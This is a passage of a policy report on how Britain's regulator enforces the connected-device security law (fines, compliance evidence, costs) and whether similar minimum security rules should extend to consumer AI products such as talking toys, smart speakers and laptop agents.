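| Forfeiture order | The company loses its stock, which OPSS may destroy | A court finds a probable breach that the company is unlikely to fix |

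OPSS must normally give ten days' warning before it issues a compliance, stop or recall notice, though it can skip the warning for an urgent stop or recall. Disobeying one of these notices is a crime, punishable by a fine. Before OPSS issues a penalty notice, it gives the company 28 days to respond.

An appeal suspends any of these notices, even an urgent stop notice, until the tribunal decides. An importer could therefore appeal and keep selling the camera without disobeying the notice. The importer would still break the Act if it knew about the password, and OPSS could warn the public in the meantime. If OPSS stops sales and was wrong about the breach, the government may have to compensate the company. These rules protect honest businesses, but they also give OPSS a reason to try persuasion first.

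The maximum fine for a breach is £10 million or 4% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

| Annual revenue | 4% of revenue | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million | £80,000 | £10 million |
| £100 million | £4 million | £10 million |
| £250 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| £1 billion | £40 million | £40 million |

The percentage sets the limit only for companies with revenue above £250 million. A company with revenue of £2 million could in theory face a fine of five times its revenue, but the fine must be proportionate. According to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), OPSS usually bases the initial amount on the harm, the company's culpability and its market position, then adjusts it for factors such as prompt disclosure or profit from the breach. If the breach continues after the payment deadline, OPSS can add up to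 £20,000 a day, or £7.3 million over a year.

Collecting a fine from the Chinese maker could be difficult. British courts can enforce the debt, but that helps little if the company has no assets in Britain. A foreign maker may appoint a British representative, but the Act does not require one. OPSS might have more success with the importer or the shop, since it can order either to recall the camera even though the maker caused the fault. If OPSS has nobody to serve with a recall notice, the government can collect the cameras itself and pay the customers who return them.

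### What OPSS has done

In the year to March 2026, OPSS completed over 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 manufacturers' policies for handling security reports, according to OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26*. It bought products such as smart locks, plugs, thermostats and children's devices, and reviewed the relevant websites. When it found breaches, it generally helped companies correct them. Its account of this work doesn't give the number of products that failed.

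OPSS publishes all its formal enforcement actions every six months, according to a government answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The latest list, covering October 2025 to March 2026, contains no notice or penalty under the Act. Its entries concern an Ethernet cable, external doors, toys and foaming soap.

The delivery report also covers the previous six months. Its section on connected products mentions no formal action and describes the year's work as partly "building evidence for future enforcement". OPSS had therefore probably made little or no use of its formal powers under the Act by March 2026. The published lists would not show any action since then.

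OPSS is stricter in some other industries. In the same year, it carried out unannounced inspections of 28 makers of a type of toughened glass and served nine notices banning the supply of non-compliant products.

### Did makers comply, and was it worth the cost?

The government's best evidence on compliance dates from before OPSS could enforce the rules. Only 33 manufacturers took part in the survey that DSIT published in 2024, so the researchers also looked for public evidence of compliance at 70 companies.

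| Rule | Makers that said they complied for all products | Companies with public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 17 of 33 (52%) | 32 of 70 (46%), including partial compliance |
| Contact for security reports | 19 of 33 (58%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |

The gap on reporting contacts suggests that the makers willing to talk were better than average or rated themselves too highly. For 34 of the 70 companies, the researchers could not tell whether the company had published support periods.

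Of the 33, 25 said they were fully aware of the law's specific provisions, so ignorance of the law was not the main problem. For each rule, at least 85% thought they would probably comply by the deadline. The fieldwork ended in April 2024, so the survey cannot show whether they did. OPSS could now help answer this by publishing the failure rates from its own checks.

DCMS (2021) put the Act's net benefit at £6.8 billion. Two years later, DCMS estimated a net cost of £193 million, including £21.8 million a year for businesses. The estimate changed because the department stopped counting the benefits. It had little evidence for its assumption about how many attacks the rules would prevent. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such estimates for the government, considered the new method more robust.

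On the 2023 figures, the rules would break even if they prevented about £193 million of harm. That is less than 3% of the benefit DCMS first predicted, so the rules could be worthwhile even if that prediction was far too optimistic. However, the 2023 assessment also greatly increased the number of incidents the rules would have to prevent to break even, and the committee wanted a clearer explanation of the increase.

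Businesses account for £187.3 million of the net cost. The other £5.9 million is probably mostly the government's own costs, including enforcement. Over ten years, that would be less than £1 million a year to police thousands of products, which may partly explain why OPSS relies on advice.

DCMS promised an interim review after two and a half years, which would be late October 2026, and a full review after five. Officials were still collecting evidence for the interim review in August. IoTSF, an industry body for the security of connected devices, arranged a meeting between its members and officials on 14 August. The topics included the cost of complying, the effects on businesses and consumers, and how Britain should respond to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Makers and retailers can tell officials what the rules cost, but they are less able to say whether fewer cameras have been hacked.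 The committee had already asked for clearer measures of the policy's impact.

### A workable start or an empty threat?

Three days before the rules took effect, the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggested in *New connectable products regime* (2024) that OPSS might use the threat of large fines as a deterrent, but said "time will tell" how actively it would pursue compliance. In *The expanding scope of OPSS enforcement* (2024), the barristers Green and Maxwell noted that OPSS rarely prosecuted under the laws it enforced, but did so when the evidence was strong and the public interest obvious.

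There are good reasons for enforcement to begin with advice. Many breaches of the rules are just a missing web page, which a company can add in a day, and manufacturers in the government's survey found most of the rules straightforward. Copper Horse also found that more manufacturers now publish a way to report flaws. When a small company makes its first mistake, a phone call could achieve nearly as much as a large fine.

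This approach lets a careless company put off complying until OPSS contacts it. Suppose a company saves £100,000 by ignoring the rules, and OPSS fines one in every 100 such companies. The average fine would have to be £10 million, the legal maximum for most companies, to cancel out the saving. If OPSS fined one in five, £500,000 would be enough. More inspections would therefore deter careless companies better than a higher maximum fine. OPSS could still offer advice first if it set a short deadline and fined companies that missed it or repeated the breach.

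Advice is of little use when OPSS can't find the company, and many of the cheap cameras and doorbells that Which? checked on online marketplaces had no brand or website. A marketplace that sells its own stock has the same duties as a shop, but one that only hosts another company's listing probably does not, because the other company supplies the product. If that company ships the product from abroad, OPSS may have no British business to pursue.

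This gap matters because online marketplaces carried 88% of the brands that DSIT's researchers mapped. Marketplaces respond to pressure over obvious dangers. OPSS says its work with them led to the removal of tens of thousands of potentially non-compliant baby products. AliExpress and OnBuy also removed listings after OPSS served notices on two Chinese toy sellers in November 2025. OPSS could use the same approach for cameras, since an inspector can look for a support period in minutes. But a seller can return under a new name, so requiring marketplaces to check before they accept a listing would work better.

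The government consulted on new duties for marketplaces between March and June 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), marketplaces would have to design their sites so that sellers could clearly display safety information. The Department for Business and Trade's *The UK's new core product regulation market surveillance and enforcement framework* (2026) also proposed powers over warehouses that store and dispatch other companies' goods. These reforms focus on product safety at first, so ministers would need to extend them to the three security rules.

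New powers would need people to use them. Which? told the consultation that the government should review how much the system relies on local authorities' priorities, so that the system has enough expertise, skills and resources.

### Who answers for the talking toy?

In a hypothetical case, a German company sells a talking toy in Britain. It rents the toy's AI model from a French company and computers from an Irish cloud host, and parents download the toy's app from an American company's app store. The toy then repeats to one child something that a child in another family said.

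Under the Act, OPSS would turn to the German company, because the toy carries its name. Any British importer or shop would have the duties described earlier, but the other three companies would have none. Even the German company might not have broken any of the three rules, though the ICO could investigate the leak under data protection law.

If ministers wrote a rule against such leaks, they would have to decide who should answer for it.

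| Company | What it can do about the leak | Difficulty with making it responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toy company | Separate families' data and limit what it sends to the model | It may be small, and it cannot change the model |
| Model provider | Fix a flaw in the model for every toy that uses it | It may not know how the toy company uses the model |
| Cloud host | Secure its own computers | It usually doesn't control the toy company's software |
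| App store | Refuse or remove the parents' app | It can't see what happens on the toy company's servers |

The toy company should have the main duty to comply. It chose the other companies, decided which data to send them and sold the toy to parents. It can also add protections around a model it doesn't control. If the duty fell mainly on the model provider, a careless toy company could connect a well-tested model to an unsecured database and blame the provider.

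The model provider should still have some duties, because a toy company with ten employees can't force a large provider to cooperate. The provider should warn its business customers about serious flaws and changes to the model, and answer the regulator's questions. Ministers can't impose these duties under the 2022 Act, though the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 might let them do so for a model that comes with a toy.

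The app store is most useful when the toy company ignores the regulator. But removing the app could hurt families who already own the toy, because a parent who changed phones would lose the app's controls while the toy kept talking. The store should therefore block new customers and let existing owners keep the app.

An app store has less influence over the laptop agent, which people can download from its developer's website. The agent's owner may also pay the model provider directly, so the developer and the provider may have no contract with each other. The main duty should again fall on the company that offers the product, here the developer. If volunteers wrote the agent and gave it away, there might be no company to hold responsible.

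The UK government is gathering evidence on risks that emerge after the sale of AI products, including security flaws and automated decisions, according to Mayer Brown. SCL's *UK government calls for evidence over toy safety reforms* reports that the government is also reviewing toys with AI and the duties of online marketplaces that sell toys.

### What a regulator would need to test an AI service

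An inspector can check whether cameras share a password by buying two of them. Testing a toy's conversations takes more work, because an attack may fail many times before it succeeds. If an attack works one time in 20, an inspector needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Testing 40 such attacks on 15 toys would take 35,400 attempts.

OPSS already does some detailed technical testing. In 2025/26 it tested 15 models of electric vehicle charge point and recorded 70 results for each. The toys would need many more tests. Software could run them, but OPSS would need staff who can design attacks on language models and staff who can test apps and cloud services.

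The inspectors would also need access that shoppers do not have. To check whether a smart speaker limits what a hijacked model can do, they would need a version they could connect to a dummy model. They should compare it with a speaker bought anonymously, in case the company gave them a safer version. They would also need records of which model answered each request, and permission from the model provider, which might otherwise mistake the tests for a real attack and block them.

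OPSS can demand information under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, but it may struggle to enforce a demand against a provider with no British office. Ministers could instead make access a condition of selling the product. The toy company would then have to choose a provider that agreed by contract to allow tests and give OPSS the records. Some providers might refuse, which would leave small toy companies with fewer models.

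## How a voluntary code became law for devices, and how far AI has followed

Britain so far has only a voluntary code for AI security, so inspectors have no binding rules to test AI products against. The rules for devices also began as a voluntary code.

### Two timelines

| Step | Devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary British code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| Technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
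| European standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| Decision to legislate | April 2021 | None |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Enforceable rules | April 2024 | None |

The device code had 13 guidelines. ETSI, a European standards body that is independent of the EU, refined them slightly and turned them into the standard EN 303 645. Three of the guidelines, on passwords, reporting flaws and updates, led to the British rules. Chen and Urquhart list the other ten:

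- store passwords and other sensitive security data safely
- communicate securely
- leave attackers as few ways in as possible
- make sure that nobody has tampered with the software
- protect personal data
- cope with outages
- monitor the data that products send back
- make it easy to delete personal data
- make products easy to install and maintain
- check the data that a product receives

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles. It argues that AI needs its own code because it has weaknesses that other software lacks, including indirect prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. ETSI's specification divided the principles into 72 requirements, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025).

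The European standard for AI, EN 304 223, is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025). It groups the 13 principles by stage of a system's life, with nine for design and development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system complies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but adoption doesn't oblige any company to follow it.

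The AI code became a European standard in about ten months, half the time the device code took. Ten months after the device standard was published, the government decided to legislate. On that schedule, it would have announced an AI security law in about October 2026, and the rules would take effect in late 2029.

### Why voluntary adoption was not enough

DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) concluded that the voluntary approach had not worked. Its main evidence was that over 90% of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK lacked a good enough programme for handling reports of security flaws. But that figure comes from a 2018 review, and the final code was not published until October of that year, so manufacturers had had little time to follow it.

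Copper Horse's survey later provided stronger evidence. Two years after the code came out, fewer than one in five manufacturers had a way for people to report flaws. At the 2018 to 2022 rate of increase, the share would not have reached 100% until about 2039.

The UK government's *Government response to the call for views on consumer connected product* (2021) added two reasons to legislate. The market was growing faster than good practice was spreading, and there was now an international standard that manufacturers already knew.

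AI has such a standard too, but there is less evidence that its voluntary code has failed. Piao and colleagues found a reporting route at 64% of the AI companies they studied, a far higher share than among device makers in 2018. But their sample included few small firms, and they finished collecting policies only seven months after the code came out. Ministers could get better evidence by checking 100 talking toys, speakers and agents against a few of the code's provisions, then repeating the check a year later.

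### How 13 guidelines became three

Officials and the NCSC considered how much each guideline would protect people, how much it would burden manufacturers, and how easily an inspector could check it. They thought making all 13 compulsory would heavily burden manufacturers with international supply chains, especially small ones. They chose three that addressed serious risks such as Mirai and were easier to test because, as DCMS put it, "products either meet these requirements or they do not".

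Ministers did not adopt even these three guidelines in full. The third is "keep software updated", but the rule only requires a maker to publish how long it will provide updates. Ministers enacted the part that an inspector could check in minutes and left the rest voluntary.

DCMS's *Mandating security requirements for consumer 'IoT' products* (2019) estimated a ten-year net benefit of about £2.1 billion for the three rules and £3.1 billion for all 13 guidelines with a label. But these estimates left out the cost of changing the products, which the department expected to be significant, and counted less than £10,000 in costs for the three rules across the whole industry. They therefore could not show whether the other ten guidelines were worth their cost.

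The Open Rights Group's *Response to the consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals* supported a staged approach but wanted more of the proposals than the initial three to become law immediately. The government promised to add further guidelines "in small steps", but more than two and a half years after the rules took effect, the law still contains three.

### Which AI principles would pass the same tests?

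The AI code was popular as a voluntary measure. In a 2024 government call for views, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. But a company may endorse a principle that it would not want a regulator to enforce.

The number of requirements is also a problem. OPSS completed just over 100 product assessments in the year to March 2026. Checking 100 products against 72 requirements rather than three would raise the number of checks from 300 to 7,200, and many of the 7,200 would be inside the companies' own systems.

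The table applies the three tests to each principle.

| Principle | Main strength or weakness as a legal minimum | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff awareness | Training records don't show that a product is secure | No |
| 2. Secure design | Limits on what the AI may do prevent serious harm, and an inspector can test them | In part |
| 3. Risk management | An inspector can see that a risk assessment exists, but not easily whether it is good | No |
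| 4. Human responsibility | An inspector can test whether the product asks before a risky action | In part |
| 5. Tracking assets | A list of the company's systems and data helps its staff but protects buyers only indirectly | No |
| 6. Secure infrastructure | Logins and a contact for reports are cheap and easy to check | In part |
| 7. Secure supply chain | Vetting suppliers is a heavy burden for a small firm | No |
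| 8. Documentation | Records help after an attack but don't prevent one | Only as a supporting duty |
| 9. Testing | The result depends too much on who designs the test | Not yet |
| 10. Communication with users | Data protection law already requires much of this | No |
| 11. Updates | An end date is cheap to publish and easy to check | In part |
| 12. Monitoring | It is hard to check from outside and may mean recording more of what people say at home | No |
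| 13. Disposal of data and models | A company can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy | No |

This leaves four rules. A maker would have to:

1. publish a contact for reports of security flaws, including flaws in the model
2. require a credential on every route to the model's controls or a user's data
3. give the AI few permissions by default and have ordinary software ask the user before risky actions
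4. publish when security updates and the service itself will end

The first and last are close to existing device rules. The third would probably prevent the most harm, but ministers would have to rewrite the code's wording. Under the code, an AI system should have permissions on other systems "only" as its functions require, and a speaker maker could argue that a voice assistant needs permission to unlock doors. A rule that unlocking must be off until the owner turns it on would leave much less room for interpretation.

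The code also requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This would make a poor law because no maker can guarantee it. The code itself says that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place.

One provision outside the shortlist would be useful in contracts. If a model provider finds a threat it can't fix, it must tell the company using the model, such as a toy maker, and that company must tell its users, such as parents.

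### The British government's position

The government has not published a plan for compulsory security rules on consumer AI products. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

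On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was asked about a dedicated AI bill and indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists the compact's four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that does good rather than harm. None of these aims is specific to products in the home.

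Parliament is closer to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to it on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

On 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to the bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.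 If so, the clause could apply to the company that provides a talking toy's AI model, which the 2022 Act can't. But the power to inspect that company would not set a support period for the toy or limit what the toy does.

Responsibility for cyber security and AI policy is now split between two departments. In July 2026 Burnham abolished DSIT, which had run cyber policy since 2023. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reports that cyber policy went to DCMS, where the device rules began, while AI policy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* confirms the move to the Cabinet Office but does not mention cyber security policy. Neither source specifies which department is responsible for the AI security code. It could be either, although DCMS seems the more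 natural fit for rules on products.

OPSS was part of the business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A security rule for talking toys could therefore need one department to write it, another to advise on the AI and a third to enforce it.

### Australia copied the device rules, and the EU went further

Australia made the same three rules compulsory under its Cyber Security Act 2024, for devices made from 4 March 2026. Like Britain's law, the Act covers smart speakers and connected toys and exempts laptops. Unlike Britain's, it also exempts smartphones, so its rules don't apply even to an AI assistant preinstalled on a phone. This suggests that a short list of rules is easy for another country to adopt, but the Act doesn't extend those rules to AI supplied as software.

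The EU's Cyber Resilience Act uses a broader definition. It covers hardware and software products whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. It also covers remote data processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the maker designed the processing software or is responsible for its development.

The law came into force in December 2024. Its duty to report attacks already applies, and most of the rest applies from 11 December 2027. Products will then need secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, and makers must not sell them with known flaws that attackers could exploit. The full list of requirements is much longer than Britain's.

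The four example products would fare better under this law than under the British one.

| Product | Does EU law cover it? | What about the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | Yes | Covered, because the speaker's maker runs its own model and the speaker needs it |
| Talking toy | Yes, even if it reaches the internet only through a phone | A rented general-purpose model is probably not the toy maker's remote processing, but the maker must still consider the risks it brings |
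| Chatbot | Yes as a phone app, but generally not as a website | Covered behind the app if the same company developed it |
| Laptop agent | Yes, if its developer supplies it commercially | Probably not covered as part of the agent if the owner connects it to another company's model |

The law treats smart-home assistants and connected toys that talk as "important" products. Makers can assess their own products only if they fully apply recognised European standards or certification schemes; otherwise, an outside body must be involved. This is stricter than Britain's statement of compliance, which any maker can sign on its own.

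The EU's AI Act, a separate law, classifies AI systems by risk. If a product counts as high-risk, meeting the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act generally satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. An ordinary chatbot or music speaker is unlikely to be high-risk, so the Cyber Resilience Act matters more for its security. The AI Act also requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them. This could help a toy maker that pays to use such a model, but it would not make the toy maker use the model safely.

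### Should Britain legislate now?

The government's promise to add to the device rules is the best precedent for extending them to AI. Ministers could use section 2(3) of the 2022 Act to write rules for assistants that come with speakers and toys. These rules would not cover browser chatbots or most laptop agents, and they would not bind model providers. Those gaps are good reasons to pass another law for software, but ministers should not wait for it before regulating the assistants in devices.

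The cost to small firms is a more serious objection. In 2019 DCMS expected any compulsory minimum to burden them most and perhaps keep some out of the market. But publishing a contact page and an end date for security updates costs little, and a toy that can't unlock doors or send messages has few permissions to limit. The expensive requirements would fall mostly on makers of powerful assistants, which are more dangerous.

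Another option is to copy the EU. Several respondents to the 2019 consultation wanted British rules to align with EU and international ones, which would reduce the extra work for a company selling the same speaker in Britain and France. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to risk, which resembles the EU's AI Act more than its product security law.

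The main argument against copying the Cyber Resilience Act is that most of it is untested, and that a small British toy maker that doesn't export would have to meet the whole list of requirements for the first time. Britain could instead copy only the Act's scope, and apply just the four rules above to software as well as devices. This would cover the laptop agent without requiring its developer to meet dozens of requirements.

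The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, would build on existing law and good practice. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) is about leading AI companies rather than consumer products. It argues that better monitoring and sandboxing (running a program where it can't affect other systems) could have prevented or limited a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It also argues that new laws should close gaps in existing law and focus on risks that have already caused incidents.

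This is a good argument against rules based on speculation, but not against the four rules. Limiting an agent's permissions is a long-established security practice, and the calendar attack on Google's assistant demonstrated the risk. Existing law also leaves a clear gap, since no British product rule requires a laptop agent to have a login. And good practice spreads slowly when buyers can't see it, as happened with the device code.

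*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks responded to the plans for the cyber bill by warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". She also praised the plans' focus on detecting threats and reporting incidents. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login systems, wanted the government to consider adding "kill switches" for AI agents to the bill. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in which rules the government chooses.

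Consumer groups have made more specific demands about devices. Which? criticised ministers for not considering a minimum support period, and Consumer Reports wants to prevent companies that buy a device maker's assets from abandoning its customers. Both demands matter even more for an AI product that stops working when its service closes.

Rapid change in AI methods is a good reason to delay a rule that names a particular defence or sets a pass mark for resisting attacks, since either could be out of date within months. It is a much weaker reason to delay the four rules, which mostly concern the software and promises around the model. For example, a speaker should ask for confirmation before it unlocks a door, whichever model it uses. If a rule did become outdated, ministers could amend it by regulations, as they have already done for devices.

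Waiting for an international agreement has a better justification, because most consumer AI products come from companies that sell worldwide. But the device rules took three years from the decision to legislate to enforcement. If Britain decided only after the G20 summit in November 2027 and moved at the same speed, its AI rules would start in late 2030. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to introduce safeguards before the summit. Britain did have some international agreement before it decided to legislate on devices. In July 2019 it joined Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US in committing to align their approaches, according to DCMS, and by 2021 it could also rely on an international standard. But AI security now has a European standard too, which ministers could build on.

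The last objection is that if the minimum is low, firms will do no more than meet it. One respondent warned DCMS of a "race to the bottom" in which companies would meet the three rules and ignore the other ten guidelines. This is plausible where buyers can't tell which products exceed the minimum. For example, a toy maker gains little by limiting its AI more strictly than the law requires if parents never find out.

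Firms seem to offer longer support periods when buyers can compare them. Motorola promised years of updates for its flagship phone without any British law requiring it, but its cheapest phone had almost none left. A legal minimum would have helped buyers of the cheapest phone most.

The three device rules have also remained the most the law requires for longer than the government suggested they would. Ministers could reduce the risk of a similar delay for AI by writing dates for reviewing the minimum into the law, and by requiring the government at each review either to add a rule or to publish its reasons for not doing so.
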